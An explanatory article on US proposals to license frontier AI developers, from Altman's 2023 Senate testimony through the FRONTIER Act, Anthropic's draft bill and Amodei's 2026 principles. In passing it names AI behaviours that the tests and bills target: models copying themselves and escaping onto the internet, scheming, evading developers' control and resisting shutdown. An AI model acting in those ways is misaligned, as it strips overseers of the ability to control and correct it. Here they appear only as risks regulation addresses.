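# Licensing frontier AI developers and the objection that it protects incumbents

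## What a licence to develop frontier AI is, and who first asked for one

Licensing frontier AI would require a company to get permission from a public authority before training, or before releasing, the most capable artificial intelligence models. The authority could later suspend or withdraw that permission. The rule would apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet achieved, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The idea entered national politics in the United States on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing requirement. Supporters want a check that applies before any harm occurs and does not require predicting what the harm will be. Critics expect licensing to favour incumbents, the companies already established in a market when a rule takes effect, over later entrants,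 and Altman's position as head of an incumbent strengthened that objection.

### What a licence adds to other rules

Governments have milder tools than licensing, including disclosure, registration, auditing and liability in court. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares licensing with the first three.

Under a licensing rule, a company cannot sell a finished model until an authority approves it, and selling it without approval breaks the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. Disclosure, registration, audit and liability rules let the company sell without that approval. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish certain facts, such as its test results. Registration requires it to tell an authority about the model. In an audit, an outsider checks the model or the company's practices against some standard and reports the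 findings. Liability lets people who suffer harm sue afterwards, and it restrains the company beforehand only as far as the company fears having to pay damages.

When an understaffed authority fails to act, a developer can still release its model under a registration system but must wait under a licensing system. Supporters of licensing like this because it leaves the developer to make the case for safety, while critics dislike it because every week of delay costs the applicant money. Real laws can blur the line. An authority that must license anyone who files the right form is in effect running a registry, and a registry comes close to a licensing office if its keeper can strike a company off and then ban its models. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts registration of frontier models as legal infrastructure, which governments build so that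 they can make and apply rules at all.

Licensing also depends on safety standards, because without them a licensing officer has nothing to test an application against. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, divides regulation into setting safety standards, giving regulators sight of what developers are doing, and making developers comply. Licensing is one way to make developers comply. Another is a supervisor with the power to find and punish breaches but no duty to approve anything in advance. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), raises the practical objection that a dedicated agency and workable criteria would take months or years to set up. The brief adds that many of its worries also apply to registration,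 disclosure and auditing.

In the United States, a licensing requirement must also be constitutional. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine model licensing under the First Amendment, which protects speech. They think the amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, but not enough to rule out regulation.

### The company, the training run and the release

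"An AI licence" can mean permission for three quite different things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A licence for the company works like a bank's. The authority looks at who runs the developer, how well it guards its models against theft, and whether it has told the truth in the past. The authority can withdraw the licence to stop everything the company does at once, including work that no outsider has seen. Neither of the narrower licences gives it that power. But a sound company can still build a dangerous model, and this licence doesn't require anyone to examine the model itself. It also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no record to show.

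A licence for the training run lets the authority stop a model from being built. This matters for harms that can happen before release, such as thieves copying the model, staff misusing it, or the model itself evading its developers' control during testing. But the authority has to decide before there is a model to examine. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, which is why they define frontier models as those that *could* have such capabilities. The authority would therefore be judging the developer's plans and precautions, and the size of the run.

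By the time of release, people can test the model. A licence at this stage resembles the approval of a new drug, and it allows finer decisions than the other two because the authority can permit a limited release or require particular safeguards instead of refusing outright. It comes too late to prevent problems inside the company before release. Approval is also close to final for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Withdrawing the licence would not remove the copies people already have. Anderljung and colleagues treat release as the main case, and write of licensing deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI.

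A licensing law needs a threshold, a measured quantity above which the rule applies. That quantity might be the amount of computation used in training, a company's revenue or research spending, or what the model can do in tests. A rule that requires approval for every model above the threshold, whatever harm the model might cause, is a general gate. The alternative is a set of hazard-specific safeguards, each aimed at one danger, such as help with biological weapons.

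### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery. Hendrix published a rush transcript the same day (*Transcript*, 2023).

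Altman opened by suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. His written statement, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, instead suggested "licensing or registration requirements". Registration would require developers only to give notice, not to ask permission, so the written statement did not commit him to licensing.

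Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can just decide one day to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission licenses the plant and governs how the owner builds it. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence as well. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had already been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that issues a licence "and can take it away", and Altman replied that this should clearly be part of an agency's powers. Montgomery did not want a new agency, but when Graham pressed her on whether a company should need a licence to produce such a tool, she answered "some of them potentially, yes".

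The witnesses stated the three positions most plainly a little later, when Senator John Kennedy asked each of them what they would do as king or queen for a day.

Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could revoke the licence, and would enforce safety standards. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. In the terms set out above, he wanted a licence for the whole effort plus a test at release. When Hawley asked about a six-month pause in development, Altman said that what mattered was safety standards a model must pass before training.

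Marcus wanted a safety review before any widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, and an agency that would keep monitoring products afterwards and could recall them. To get a licence, a developer would have to show outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms. He was willing to let companies do research, and even release a product to a million or ten million people, but he wanted it reviewed before it reached a hundred million.

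Montgomery asked for rules on the uses of AI, an approach IBM calls precision regulation. The law would identify the riskiest uses, put the strictest duties on those, and leave the underlying technology alone. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for material to commit election fraud, which makes it unclear how a rule about uses would separate the two in advance. This was the best argument made that morning for regulating the model instead of the use, though Hirono had just said that she could not picture a licensing scheme big enough for the job. Montgomery later softened a little, agreeing with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

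Altman replied to Hirono's doubts that he wanted the licence for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, and not for what models could do in 2023. By that standard, nothing OpenAI was then selling would have needed one. A sympathetic listener would see a company trying to prepare early, but a suspicious one would notice that OpenAI was already selling to the public and that the barrier to entry would come only afterwards.

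Altman insisted several times that the licensing requirement should spare small companies. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law would cover, he said that it should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, which the authority would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and gave as examples a model that can manipulate what people believe or do and a model that could help create novel biological agents. Later he told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us, it should be on Google", and on the few other leading companies. He said smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules, because a smaller model can also do great harm, but should not face burdens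 that only a company of OpenAI's size could manage.

A computing threshold would require a licence for every very large model, while a list of dangerous capabilities would require one only for models that have a listed capability. A model with a danger nobody had listed would therefore not need a licence. Altman preferred the capability threshold, which is more precise but less general than the computing threshold he called easiest.

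On whether a licence would entrench the leading companies, Altman told Booker that few companies could train frontier models anyway, "just because of the resources required". If so, the expense already keeps most competitors out, and a licence adds little. But this defence weakens once training gets cheaper or a newcomer raises enough money, because the licence could then keep out a company that could otherwise compete.

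Hawley said an agency might work, but he was sceptical because he thought the interests that agencies regulate usually end up controlling them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed that Congress give anyone harmed by generative AI the right to go to court. Altman said he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be good. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more, and that some harms, such as mass-produced misinformation, fit no existing legal claim. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful by itself.

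### OpenAI's and Microsoft's proposals

Two written plans appeared within ten days. On 22 May Altman and his fellow founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems far more capable than any then existing. They proposed an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes around the world. It would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Companies could start by adopting the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The authority should limit itself to existential risk, they wrote, and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

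The list of powers does not include approving a training run in advance. The word "licenses" appears only in the exemption, under which companies and open-source projects below the threshold should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". This implies that developers above the threshold would need licences.

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), dated 25 May, endorses Altman's call with a much more detailed plan, and supports a new regulator to run the scheme. A developer would need one licence to train a highly capable model and another to deploy it. To get them, it would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the model for dangerous or surprising capabilities, have insiders and outsiders test it before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way. Microsoft proposed starting with a threshold based on computing power, which it considered imperfect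 and unlikely to last, and moving soon afterwards to one based on capability.

Microsoft also wanted governments to license the data centres. Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that it is hard to do in secret, and the data centre's operator is well placed to notice it. Under the plan, an operator would have to meet standards of physical and computer security and help the regulator confirm that its customers hold the right licences. It might also report any use of computing power that looks like a large training run. These duties are modelled on those of banks, which must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. Licensing data centres would give the regulator a second way to enforce the licensing of developers, but it would also create a second licensed industry, in which Microsoft was a leading firm. Microsoft did say that developers should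 have several operators to choose from, or be able to build their own centre to the same standard.

The two companies' support for licensing was not independent, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had built the supercomputer in Iowa on which OpenAI trained its GPT models. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) noted the partnership when it reported the plan. In September, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) backed the licensing regime in a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had drawn up for Congress. Altman later changed his position.

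### The objections

Senators or witnesses raised four objections on 16 May that have persisted since the proposal was first made. The first is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Hawley said this normally happens to American agencies, and Marcus also named it as a danger. The second is that a licence entrenches incumbents by creating an entry barrier, a cost or delay that falls harder on newcomers than on established companies. Marcus treated these two objections as one, but an honest agency with expensive procedures would still keep small companies out. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that OpenAI or Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval far more easily than a start-up can. The third objection is the cost of enforcement. Blumenthal, who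 had spent 20 years enforcing the law as attorney general of Connecticut, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. The fourth is offshoring, the movement of development to countries with lighter rules or the loss of business to developers already there. Altman himself told Welch that regulation might slow American companies until China or someone else got ahead, and Microsoft conceded in its blueprint that anyone with access to a model's trained parameters can easily move them across a border.

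## What the bills and draft laws would require

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the licensing proposals that followed the hearing, or any of the milder proposals. The proposals differ most on whether a developer could release a finished model before the authority has acted. A framework that four senators published in 2024 would require the developer to wait. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the developer release the model, and the government could stop it only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

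### The Senate frameworks of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, four months after the hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for a law. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. The senators' example of a general-purpose model was GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, so the licence would have covered the kind of product that Altman had told Hirono he wanted to exempt.

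To hold a licence, a company would have to run programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The licence would mainly cover the company. The oversight body would check that the developer had the right procedures, and could audit it, but the framework does not describe an approval for each model. Two provisions respond to concerns raised at the hearing. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff are meant to guard against capture, and injured people would have a right to sue, which Hawley had asked for. The framework has no computing threshold, no schedule of fines and no appeal process. Under a heading about licensing, it also has companies "register" with the body, so a bill based on it could have created either a licensing system or a registration system.

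Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a narrower and more exact plan in April 2024. It addresses only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations that are either general-purpose or intended by their developers for work in one of those four fields. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would have to know their customers and report large purchases, much as Microsoft had proposed for data centres. Developers would have to notify the authority before a large training run, meet security standards during it, and get a licence before releasing the model.

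The licence would come in tiers. The authority could let a developer release a low-risk model with open weights and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. Although licensing is the strictest kind of control, the authority could consider only whether the developer had built in enough protection against the four listed dangers. A model that passed on those would get its licence even if officials knew of a fifth danger. The senators did not settle who would run the scheme, and suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a committee of existing ones. Romney and his colleagues turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

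### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal followed up in September 2025 with a bill that would require the Energy Department to test frontier models before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution. The threshold would therefore be slow to adjust as developers learn to build more capable models with the same number of operations.

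A covered developer would have to take part in the department's testing programme and hand over code, training data, model weights and other technical material on request. Until it complied, it could not deploy the model in interstate or foreign commerce, including by open-source release. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would have 90 days after enactment to start testing. Its testers would try to break each model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those they expect attackers to use. They would look for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, attacks on infrastructure, scheming by the model, and damage to civil liberties or competition.

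The terms that Biometric Update reports are looser than its description of them as pre-market approval. They ban deployment only by a developer that is not complying with the programme. If the department tested a model and found that it would help a terrorist, it would send the developer a formal risk report and use the finding to write standards and contingency plans. The developer would by then have done what the law requires, and none of the reported terms lets the department refuse release because of a bad result, although it could delay release by asking for more material.

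The bill defers the decision on a true licence. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results and including proposals for licensing requirements. The Secretary would also have to prepare options, "including potential nationalization", in case testing suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

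Daniel Ho of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told lawmakers that testing before deployment is important but not enough, and urged them to add a system for reporting harm afterwards. The bill provides only annual updates to Congress for this purpose. The gap matters more because the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model with known faults and the department would have no standing way to learn what those faults led to.

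### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes furthest. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

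Below that line, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body was running and had set clear rules and "model review processes". The summary includes no requirement that each model be approved after the pause, but making the pause depend on a review process strongly suggests a licence, one that would cover development as well as release. The new body would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of scientific advisers. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

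The bill's effect depends heavily on how the first definition is read. If "match or exceed" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" is read broadly, it could cover models that companies were already selling in 2026, and the bill would take those products off the market. Under a narrow reading, it would cover nothing yet built, and most of the bill's effect would come from the pause. The agency would presumably have to choose between these readings, and the summary includes no test for doing so.

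### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the most detailed of the texts. It divides developers into tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

A frontier developer is any company that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It must publish a report on each new model by the day of release and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. A *large* frontier developer is one that over the past three years has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework, have an outside auditor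 check each year whether it follows that framework, and register with the department. A *very large* frontier developer is one that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to assess developers' safety measures.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape, which is what Altman had asked for in 2023. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. If a more efficient training method let a developer build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it.

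**Registration.** A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is registration rather than licensing, despite the wording. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting one that is complete and paid for. The requirement therefore gives the government a list of developers but no control over what they build. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of the same section.

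To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for judging developers. The plan covers its tests and measures, its staff's qualifications, how it will get developers to correct the problems it finds, and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate. Verifiers judge a developer's precautions sufficient if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Marcus suggested much the same standard to the senators in 2023, but he wanted developers to meet it before they got a licence to release a model.

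The bill treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or the model escapes the control of its developer or user. The verifier's task does not cover other dangers, such as mass manipulation of voters.

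At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will address any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the verifier's opinion and publish a redacted version of the report. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for instance after an accident. The assessments cover models that a company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

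The bill is weaker when the verifier's opinion is unfavorable. A developer faces a fine of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire a verifier, denies the verifier access, skips a report or misstates something important, but not if it carries on with a model after the verifier has judged the precautions inadequate. The Under Secretary's later rules might fill some of this gap, since the bill calls for provisions on when corrective action becomes mandatory. As the text stands, a poor assessment would embarrass the developer and alert the government but would not require the developer to stop.

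The verification duty would also start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first verifier is licensed to hire one. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days and licensed a verifier the next day, developers would not have to hire one until about a year and a half after enactment.

**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an *imminent* catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after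 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it. Defying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance is a crime.

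These time limits distinguish the order from a licence, because the model can return to the market if the Secretary does nothing after 90 days. The burden of proof also falls on the Secretary rather than the developer. The danger must be imminent, so the Secretary could not use the power simply because nobody yet knew what a new model could do, which is the case that supporters of a general licensing requirement care about most.

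Orders have limited reach over open-weight models. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them, and it covers modified versions of the model. It does not appear to bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was acting alone.

**State law.** Section 9 of the July text would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or verification, or incident reporting. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The targets are statutes in California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's summary. States could keep their general laws, rules for those who use or deploy AI, and protections for minors.

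On 19 November Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that reverses the effect of that clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls the new version "floor preemption", meaning that state laws that protect people more than the federal one would stand. A companion piece, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to judge if, say, a state required more frequent reports from fewer companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of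 these reported changes would make a developer wait for approval, but the floor would leave states freer to go beyond the federal rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The judge could order a suspension only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

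The draft shares much with the FRONTIER Act, including the numbers and the 72-hour deadline for evaluators to report an imminent danger. But evaluators would only have to register with the department, while the House bill would require a licence that they could lose for poor work. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Its account of who would be covered comes from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June, which applies to companies that make very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The draft would override some state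 laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to win its case in front of a judge before it could stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the government stop the model first and defend the order in a hearing afterward. A judge is harder to pressure than a cabinet secretary, and a company might reasonably fear a politically motivated order. In June, Washington had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But going to a judge first would delay action in a situation that the draft itself defines as an emergency.

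The draft would also bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. The second criticism also applies to the House bill, to a lesser degree, because that bill makes the Secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical of Anthropic's draft, calling it "pretty reasonable" and better than what other leading developers had offered, though he also ranked it below the FRONTIER Act.

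### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published a more demanding plan under his own name in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls it an early outline of possible legislation, with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still rejects a halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

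Two of the five rules would give the government a lot of information about what goes on inside a developer, but they would not amount to a licence, because a company that complied could continue its work without asking permission. One would require a company to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The other would require it to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees.

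Under Amodei's testing principle, government agencies, or third parties that they license, would have to test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his essay on what the government could then block: "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The published principle leaves open whether a developer must wait for a decision or may go ahead unless the agency objects. Having to wait would make this a licence in the full sense, while the alternative would be a veto, under which an understaffed agency would let models through. For a company planning to spend billions on a training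 run, the two are close in practice, because few boards would commit the money without asking the agency first. The principle is therefore a licence in effect. It is also broader than the 2024 Senate framework, which required only notice before training.

The speed limit works like a licence for one use of a model. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report drawing on The Hill, quotes Amodei suggesting a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an authority could extend substantially at its discretion. During that period, a developer could not use a model much more capable than earlier ones to improve future frontier models. The rule does not address sales, so the developer could presumably earn money from the model in the meantime. The period would end if the authority did nothing, but a long enough extension would be hard to tell from a refusal. Anthropic's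 voluntary waiting period is 14 days.

The last principle comes closest to a general approval requirement. According to Infocom, a Greek outlet, it would allow the government to block the training or operation of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits if the developer's safety and security measures have not kept up. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the same idea as safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. A company that must satisfy someone else before it proceeds is in effect asking for permission, even if the law does not call it that.

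The essay replaces the standard of imminent catastrophe in Anthropic's October draft with one of unacceptable risk, and the judge's order with an administrative decision. It would also have federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the draft would override some state laws. It keeps ordinary liability, so a company could still lose a lawsuit after following every safety rule. Bullock welcomed the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of these provisions. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought the waiting periods were too short and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

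### The texts side by side

The table omits the proposals that exist only in outline and Trahan's revision, which reportedly keeps the July bill's approach. A dash means no reported rule.

| Text | Who is covered | What needs approval | Who decides | Standard | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Developers of advanced general-purpose models or of models for high-risk uses | Operating as a developer | New independent body | Programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | – | Action by the body; private lawsuits |
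| Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework (2024) | Models above 10^26 operations, if general-purpose or meant for four hazardous fields | Release; training needs notice only | Agency left open | Enough protection against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers | – | – |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Release, which depends on taking part in tests | Energy Department | Compliance with the programme; no pass mark | – | At least $1 million a day |
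| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Anyone developing advanced AI | All advanced development during the pause, probably each model afterwards; superintelligence never allowed | New cabinet-level agency | Rules still to be written | – | Corporate "death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for richer developers | Nothing; large developers must register | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal courts in Washington | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day for defying an order |
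| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | The largest developers | Nothing | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion, from three causes | – | – |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Frontier companies | Training, release and internal use, in effect | Government, with licensed testers | Unacceptable risk; safeguards that match capability | "Well-defined administrative process" | – |

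### Who should judge the model

These differences reflect a choice about who judges. The government can examine models itself, as the Energy Department would under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, or it can license private organisations to examine developers and then supervise those organisations, as under the FRONTIER Act. Amodei would accept either approach.

The argument for licensed verifiers is that the technology changes quickly, and a government department that had to rewrite its regulations each time testing methods changed would fall behind. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers judge whether each developer's framework is adequate instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, similarly argues that competing verifiers can improve their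 methods and that the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves inadequate.

The drawback is that the developer chooses its verifier. Developers have a reason to prefer a lenient verifier, and because there are few very large developers, a verifier that loses one as a client may lose much of its income. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their business to whichever agency rated their securities most generously. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to disclose their funding, lets the Under Secretary order a second review, and requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether verifiers are independent. The strongest safeguard is that the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it assessed turn out to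 lack adequate precautions. The exception is when the verifier had identified the fault and the developer failed to fix it, so verifiers have a good reason to report faults in writing.

Another provision works against this by limiting verifiers' liability. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be liable at all. Without some protection, few organisations might take on the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the provision leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only check on careless work, and the failure that leads a verifier to lose its licence may come to light only after the harm has happened.

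Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to Amodei in an essay that Common Dreams quotes. They argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose in future. If they are right, approval from either a state laboratory or a private verifier would mean little. The objection has less force against a ban or a fixed waiting period, which do not require anyone to predict what a particular model will do.

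Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI, an industry-run body that would write and enforce rules for its members. His model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Almost any firm that sells securities to the public must belong to FINRA, which examines firms before admitting them and can expel them later. Membership therefore works as a licence. If an AI body copied FINRA closely, developers would need approval from an organisation that their competitors help to run, which would make the entry-barrier objection more serious than it is for a government agency.

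FINRA also depends on a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules, can overturn its disciplinary decisions and can punish it for neglecting its duties. Federal law requires firms to join FINRA. No AI agency has comparable powers, so Congress would first have to create one, even though an industry body might seem to make such a regulator unnecessary. Otherwise, a developer could leave the industry body if it disliked the rules.

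### Where the texts stand in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats. The House referred it the same day to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

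On the day Trahan published her new summary, three other House members announced an outline for a rival effort, the SAFE AI Act: Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat; Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican; and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic's draft is a private document, and Amodei's principles and Hassabis's proposal are not written as bills.

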